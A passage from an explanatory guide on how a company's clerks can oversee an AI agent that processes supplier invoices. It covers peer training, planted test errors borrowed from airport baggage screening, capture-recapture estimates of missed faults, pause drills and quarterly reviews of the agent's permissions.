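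Two points seems achievable, but eight is harder to promise. The figure for the monthly day overstates its cost, because the clerks process real invoices and check them thoroughly. The day also helps ensure that the company has people who can still pay its suppliers if the agent fails for a week. Nobody knows how often clerks need to practise, so the company could start with a full day and change to half a day if their manual work stays accurate.

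### Colleagues as trainers

A vendor's trainer knows the product and may know which faults other customers have reported, but doesn't know the company's suppliers and has a reason to make the agent look good. The trainer's examples will probably be tidy invoices that the agent handles perfectly.

Clerks could train one another instead. In the experiment by Lam and Schaubroeck mentioned earlier, training a group's opinion leaders worked better than training people picked at random, though the experiment didn't involve AI. A colleague can explain why a supplier's form is confusing, and is still available after the vendor's trainer has left. People may also find it easier to admit to a colleague that they signed something without reading it.

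Peer trainers can pass on bad habits. If Joan teaches the others to look at the total first, all six clerks may miss the same short deliveries. The trainers should therefore work from the confirmed fault list, and the auditor could sit in on a session now and then.

The company could appoint two clerks as trainers, one who retires next year and knows the unusual suppliers, and one who is staying and can teach new colleagues about them. The vendor would brief them on the product and its known faults, and they would design the practice for everyone else. The 72 hours in the table are for that preparation. The company should relieve the clerks of other work during those hours, because trainers without time to prepare will soon go back to the vendor's slides.

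### Is training a way to blame staff for bad design?

Some clerks may object that the company is training them to compensate for a product that doesn't work properly. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who are told to check the output but get hardly any means of doing so effectively.

The evidence partly supports this. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors who had all had training on AI. All of them saw ChatGPT's recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on three other AI models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher, so a change to the screen helped even doctors who had already been trained. Some of the gain may have come from the extra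 opinions, and a wrong green light could mislead people, as the green ticks described earlier seemed to.

A company can also use a training record unfairly. If Joan signs a duplicate she had no fair chance of spotting, the company might cite her certificate as proof that she knew what to look for, though it would show only that she attended. In the EU, the course may help the company meet its duty to support AI literacy, but it wouldn't make her workload reasonable.

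Some faults have no technical fix, however, and someone has to notice new ones. The game testers did better when they knew more about the task, even though the AI's advice was just as wrong. Training is a fair request when staff also have the time, information and authority to use it.

Before adding a fault from the company's list to the training, the finance manager could ask whether new instructions, an automated check or a narrower permission would prevent it. The agent's trouble with "10 units" needs a corrected instruction, so that six clerks don't have to remember it for years. If a fault is still in the practice set after two updates, she would have to explain to the clerks in writing why nobody has fixed it.

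## Checking whether staff oversight works

Three months after the launch, the finance director asks whether the clerks' checks are working. The finance manager knows that the clerks have read 3,750 invoices and returned 90, that they feel confident in their checks, and that few faults have been reported. The director can't tell from this how many faults the clerks missed.

### Figures that look reassuring

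The number of approvals shows how much work the clerks got through, whatever its quality. It is more useful when compared with the agent's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. Someone who never overrules a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing its work. If the earlier estimate is right, the clerks see six faulty invoices a day, or 375 in three months. They returned 90 invoices in that time, so they stopped at most 24% of the faulty ones.

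Confidence is also a poor guide to whether oversight works, as the coding experiment with silent defects showed. A low number of reported faults may mean that staff are keeping quiet, as in Edmondson's hospital units.

Even reviewers' overall accuracy can hide a drop in their accuracy on the questions that an AI model gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions without help, and on 61.7% when an AI model offered them three possible answers. But on the questions that the model got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop.

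### False bombs in real luggage

The most direct test is a planted error, a known fault that the employer adds to the work staff review. Airports have long used this method. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how an X-ray machine adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners who raise the alarm get a message showing whether the threat was fictional, and those who miss a fictional threat are also notified. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

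*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The threats appeared in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew about the monitoring. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

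In the study, screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real ones, so someone who scores 90% on planted threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones. The score is more useful for tracking one team over time. The study had no comparison group without planted threats, so it can't show whether planting threats made screeners more attentive.

The high scores may be partly because some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, which made it easier to spot. The effect was small overall. They estimate that without these flaws, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats instead of 11.7%. Staff could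 similarly spot a planted invoice if it had last year's date or a supplier they didn't recognise.

Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%. The invoice company should likewise retire planted invoices that every clerk recognises.

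### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the company plants 20 faulty invoices and the clerks catch 14. Their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 48% to 85%. Even if nothing changed, the number caught in two tests of 20 would differ by at least four about one time in four. If the clerks catch only 10 in the next test, the finance manager may therefore mistake chance variation for carelessness.

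With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, the company would need about 350 planted errors in each of the two tests. That many would overload the clerks, so the company will notice only large changes from one quarter to the next.

A hundred a quarter is manageable. That is fewer than two a day, or 2.7% of the invoices the clerks read, which is close to the rate at Buser's airport. At six minutes each, checking them takes ten hours and costs £200.

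The company should also count how many correct invoices the clerks return. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that someone who rejected everything would otherwise appear to have perfect detection. They recommend a standard measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects, and z converts each percentage into a position on the bell curve. A clerk who catches 85% of the faults but returns 20% of the correct invoices scores 1.04 + 0.84 = 1.88. A clerk who catches 70% and returns 5% scores 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17, so she is better at telling faulty invoices from correct ones. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases has a standard error of about 0.25, which is too large to separate these two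 clerks reliably.

Planted errors test only whether staff catch the kinds of fault that someone chose to plant. They also don't distinguish failing to notice an error from failing to report it. If Peter recognises a planted duplicate invoice and signs it anyway, he gets the same score as Joan, who didn't notice it. If the clerks catch far more planted errors in practice sessions than among live invoices, the reason may be pressure to clear the backlog, or it may be fatigue.

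A good score can also depend on the software. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a mathematical model of an organisation that chooses how much practice to pay for. With the best automated checker, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors but stops paying for practice, and its detection rate falls to 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. Although these results are modelled, not observed, they are a reason to plant some faults on the clerks' monthly day without the agent, with the automated checks switched off.

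### Planting errors among real payments

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends putting outputs known to be bad, or past near misses, among those that reviewers are asked to approve. For old cases whose correct outcome nobody knows, it suggests having someone re-examine each case with enough time and resources, then comparing the result with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The invoice company could do this with 50 old invoices to find out how many errors its reviewers miss because of the daily rush.

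In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests occasionally planting errors in AI output and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with low accuracy is a warning sign. The article cites a survey of 230 US bank professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 34% chose automation bias as the human factor posing the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, more than chose any other answer. The article names no bank that plants errors, so it is evidence of concern and advice, not of an established practice.

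Planting errors secretly could do lasting damage. If Joan discovers that management has been putting false invoices in her queue, she may reasonably wonder what else it hasn't told her. The company should explain beforehand that it will plant errors, roughly how often and why, without revealing which invoices contain them. Its original notice promised not to score anyone, so it also needs to issue a new one before it starts.

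A planted fault could also reach a real supplier. If a clerk signs a planted duplicate, the company might pay someone twice. If she spots it, she might ring the supplier to complain about a bill it never sent. Some precautions would make both much less likely:

- The auditor plants complete copies of old invoices and never alters a live one. Hold-baggage screening works similarly, with prepared images of whole bags.
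- The payment system refuses to pay anything on the auditor's list, whoever has signed it. The auditor tests this with a £1 invoice first.
- The screen reveals a planted fault as soon as the clerk signs or returns the invoice, before she contacts anyone.

Telling staff which faults were planted has a drawback. Buser and colleagues mention that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the machine shows that it contains no planted threat. So when a clerk returns an invoice that the auditor didn't plant, the screen should show her that the invoice has gone to the finance manager as a possible real fault.

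### What two reviewers both missed

Planted errors can't show how many real faults go unnoticed. To estimate that number, the company can have two clerks check the same invoices separately. Suppose the first finds 30 faults, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. Together they found 36 different faults.

The second clerk found 18 of the first clerk's 30 faults, or 60%. If she is equally good at finding all the others, her 24 faults are 60% of the total, so the total is 40. Together the clerks found 36 different faults, so neither found the other four. In general, the estimated total is the first clerk's count times the second's, divided by the number of faults both found: 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40.

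Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release animals, then count how many marked ones they catch again. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains how software engineers use it to decide whether a document needs another inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies a version for small samples to links between mathematical proofs. This version adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives an estimated total of 31 × 25 ÷ 19 − 1, or 39.8 faults. With so few faults, the number still unseen could easily be anywhere from none to about ten.

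The bigger weakness is that the formula assumes the clerks miss different things. Suppose 40 faults consist of 20 easy ones, of which each clerk finds 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 30%. Each clerk finds 24 faults, and they have 18 in common. The formula gives 24 × 24 ÷ 18 = 32. The clerks have found 30 different faults between them, so the company would believe two were left when there were ten. The estimate would also leave out any kind of fault that neither clerk could recognise.

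*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found this bias when it tested several versions of the method on real inspection data. With fewer than four inspectors, all of them substantially underestimated the number of defects, and none was accurate enough. The invoice company should therefore describe its result as "probably at least four more". It could get a better estimate by having four clerks read the same batch.

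A second AI reviewer may make the same errors as the first. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), combining six AI judges raised a score for telling right actions from wrong ones only from 0.81 to 0.85, because the judges made largely the same errors. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two AI models correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model and a group of people. This supports pairing a clerk with an AI check rather than pairing two AI checks, although a clerk and a model can also miss the same errors.

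To keep their readings as independent as possible, the clerks should review the invoices in different orders, without discussing them or seeing the agent's conclusion. Somebody also has to confirm that each fault is real and match the two lists carefully. If the auditor failed to match two of the 18 shared faults, the estimate would rise to 45.

About 10% of the invoices that the clerks normally read are faulty, so a batch with 40 faults would contain about 400 invoices, or seven days' reading. The second reading would take 40 hours and cost £800. Doing this once or twice a year is probably enough.

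### Has staff involvement changed anything?

An employer can test its reviewers well and still ignore everything they say. Some simple records would help a staff representative judge whether involvement is real.

One check is a list of staff proposals and what became of them. Suppose the clerks made 12 proposals in the first quarter. Five changed the design, four were refused with reasons, and three got no answer. The count is easy to inflate by splitting one proposal into several or, as in token consultation, by accepting only trivial ones. The clerks' representative should therefore keep the list and mark the changes that affected workload, permissions or jobs.

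Another measure is how long staff waited for an answer to their fault reports. An average can hide a long wait. If nine reports received answers in two days and the tenth took 40, the average is under six days. The company should publish the longest wait and the number of reports still open.

A check on staff oversight should record whether anyone has stopped the agent. If nobody has pressed "Pause" in three months, there may have been no serious problem, or staff may have been afraid to press it. A drill can partly answer this question. Once a quarter, a clerk presses the button without warning the finance manager, and the auditor records whether the queue freezes and how soon somebody responds.

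To test whether staff have enough information to intervene, Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished case: what happened, why, what evidence the system used, and where someone could have stepped in. If Joan needs 40 minutes to work out why the agent paid in full for a partial delivery, she is unlikely to stop the next such payment in time.

### Measuring reviewers without watching them

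Reid and colleagues recommend tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each item and the share of planted errors caught, so that an employer can protect reviewers by limiting each person's load. A supervisor could also use these figures to police reviewers, for example by ranking Joan and Peter.

Airports use planted threats to judge individual screeners. Buser and colleagues note that EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and that some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. But judging individuals this way takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. In the earlier years, about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences, they recommend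 at least 0.8, which took 214 planted threats per screener on average, and ideally 0.9, which took 481. In an older study by Hofer and Schwaninger, the scores of 333 cabin-baggage screeners were too unreliable to judge individuals even after seven months, perhaps because nearly everyone scored close to the maximum.

If four clerks share 100 planted invoices a quarter, each sees 25. Each clerk would then need more than two years to reach 214, and the vendor would have replaced the model several times by then. The company could therefore hardly rank its clerks fairly.

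Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that motivating people to oversee AI can become harder and costlier as it grows more reliable. A bonus for every planted fault caught would mainly teach clerks to recognise which faults the auditor had planted, and to return anything slightly odd just in case, though it might seem kinder than a penalty.

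It is better if only the auditor holds the results by name. Each clerk sees her own results, the team and its managers see the total for each kind of fault, and the auditor deletes the names at the end of the quarter. The company measures time per invoice for the team as a whole to set the workload, and has no good reason to count clicks or track eye movements.

The difficult case is a clerk who catches almost nothing. Five out of 25 is poor even allowing for chance, since the confidence interval runs only from 9% to 39%. Ignoring such a result would be unfair to the suppliers and to her colleagues. The clerks and the company could agree in advance that the auditor may then speak to her and, with her knowledge, to a clerk who acts as a trainer. They would first check her session lengths, her screen and the time she has for each invoice. If nothing helps, she would move to other work in the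 department at the same pay. The new notice should describe this exception, because people who discover it later will feel that the company broke its promise.

### The first quarterly review

The finance manager, the auditor, two elected clerks and someone from the warehouse meet every three months to decide what the agent may do. They agree the thresholds before they see any results, because a manager who has promised savings or a clerk who fears for her job could otherwise explain away results they don't like.

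The agent's permissions can be widened only if every condition in the second column of the table is met and both the finance manager and the clerks' representatives agree. Any single result in the third or fourth column is enough to narrow or withdraw the permissions without a vote. The thresholds are invented, and a company that pays larger bills would want stricter ones.

| Measure | Widen only if | Narrow if | Withdraw if | First quarter |
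|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | At least 80, with at most 5% of correct invoices returned | Fewer than 60 | Fewer than 40 | 70, with 4% returned |
| Faults among 625 random invoices that had passed the automated checks | 3 or fewer | 8 or more | 20 or more | 4 |
| Fault reports answered within five working days | All | Fewer than 80% | Fewer than 50% | 17 of 20 |
| "Pause" drill | Queue freezes and someone responds within an hour | Nobody responds that day | Payments continue | Froze at once, response in 40 minutes |
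| Use of access the agent should not have | None | Not applicable | Any | None |

Narrowing might mean giving the agent fewer suppliers, so the clerks can check a larger share of its work. Withdrawing means the agent stops queuing payments and the clerks take over. The company would act before the meeting if the agent changed a supplier's bank details or the "Pause" button failed.

The thresholds are also less reliable when the test is small. A team whose true catch rate is 70% would catch at least 80 of 100 planted errors only about 2% of the time. If the company planted 20 errors and required the team to catch 16, the same team would pass 24% of the time, and the agent could gain new permissions through luck.

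In the first quarter, the finance manager wants the agent to hold back part of a payment without asking a clerk. The results don't allow it, because the clerks caught only 70 planted errors, found four faults in the random sample and waited too long for three answers. Nothing calls for narrowing either. The group then looks at the planted errors by kind:

| Planted fault | Caught, out of 25 |
|---|---|
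| Duplicate bill | 23 |
| Short delivery | 20 |
| Misread unit | 19 |
| Delivery record never opened | 8 |

Twenty-five is a small number, but 8 out of 25 is low enough to be convincing. A clerk explains that the screen shows the delivery record whether or not the agent has opened it, so she can't tell whether it has. The group decides against more training and asks IT to add a software rule the company had put off, which would hold back such payments.

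This creates a problem for the next review, because without that kind of fault the clerks would have caught 62 out of 75, or 83%, and cleared the threshold without getting any better. The company is now better protected against that fault, which is a fair reason to trust the whole system more, but it would be wrong to present this as progress by the clerks. The group agrees to compare the clerks' results on the three remaining kinds with their earlier results on the same kinds, and to replace the fourth with a fault from the latest list of staff reports.

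The finance manager also has to report the hours people spend checking the agent's work. In American Banker, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business gives the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. A company that counted only the three minutes could widen an agent's permissions because of savings it had not made.

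In November the vendor replaces the model. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of assessing an agent like an apprentice, by building up evidence of its fitness over time, but evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. The group therefore decides that any permission it grants will be suspended when the model changes, until the clerks have run old invoices through the new version and a new random sample falls within the limits.
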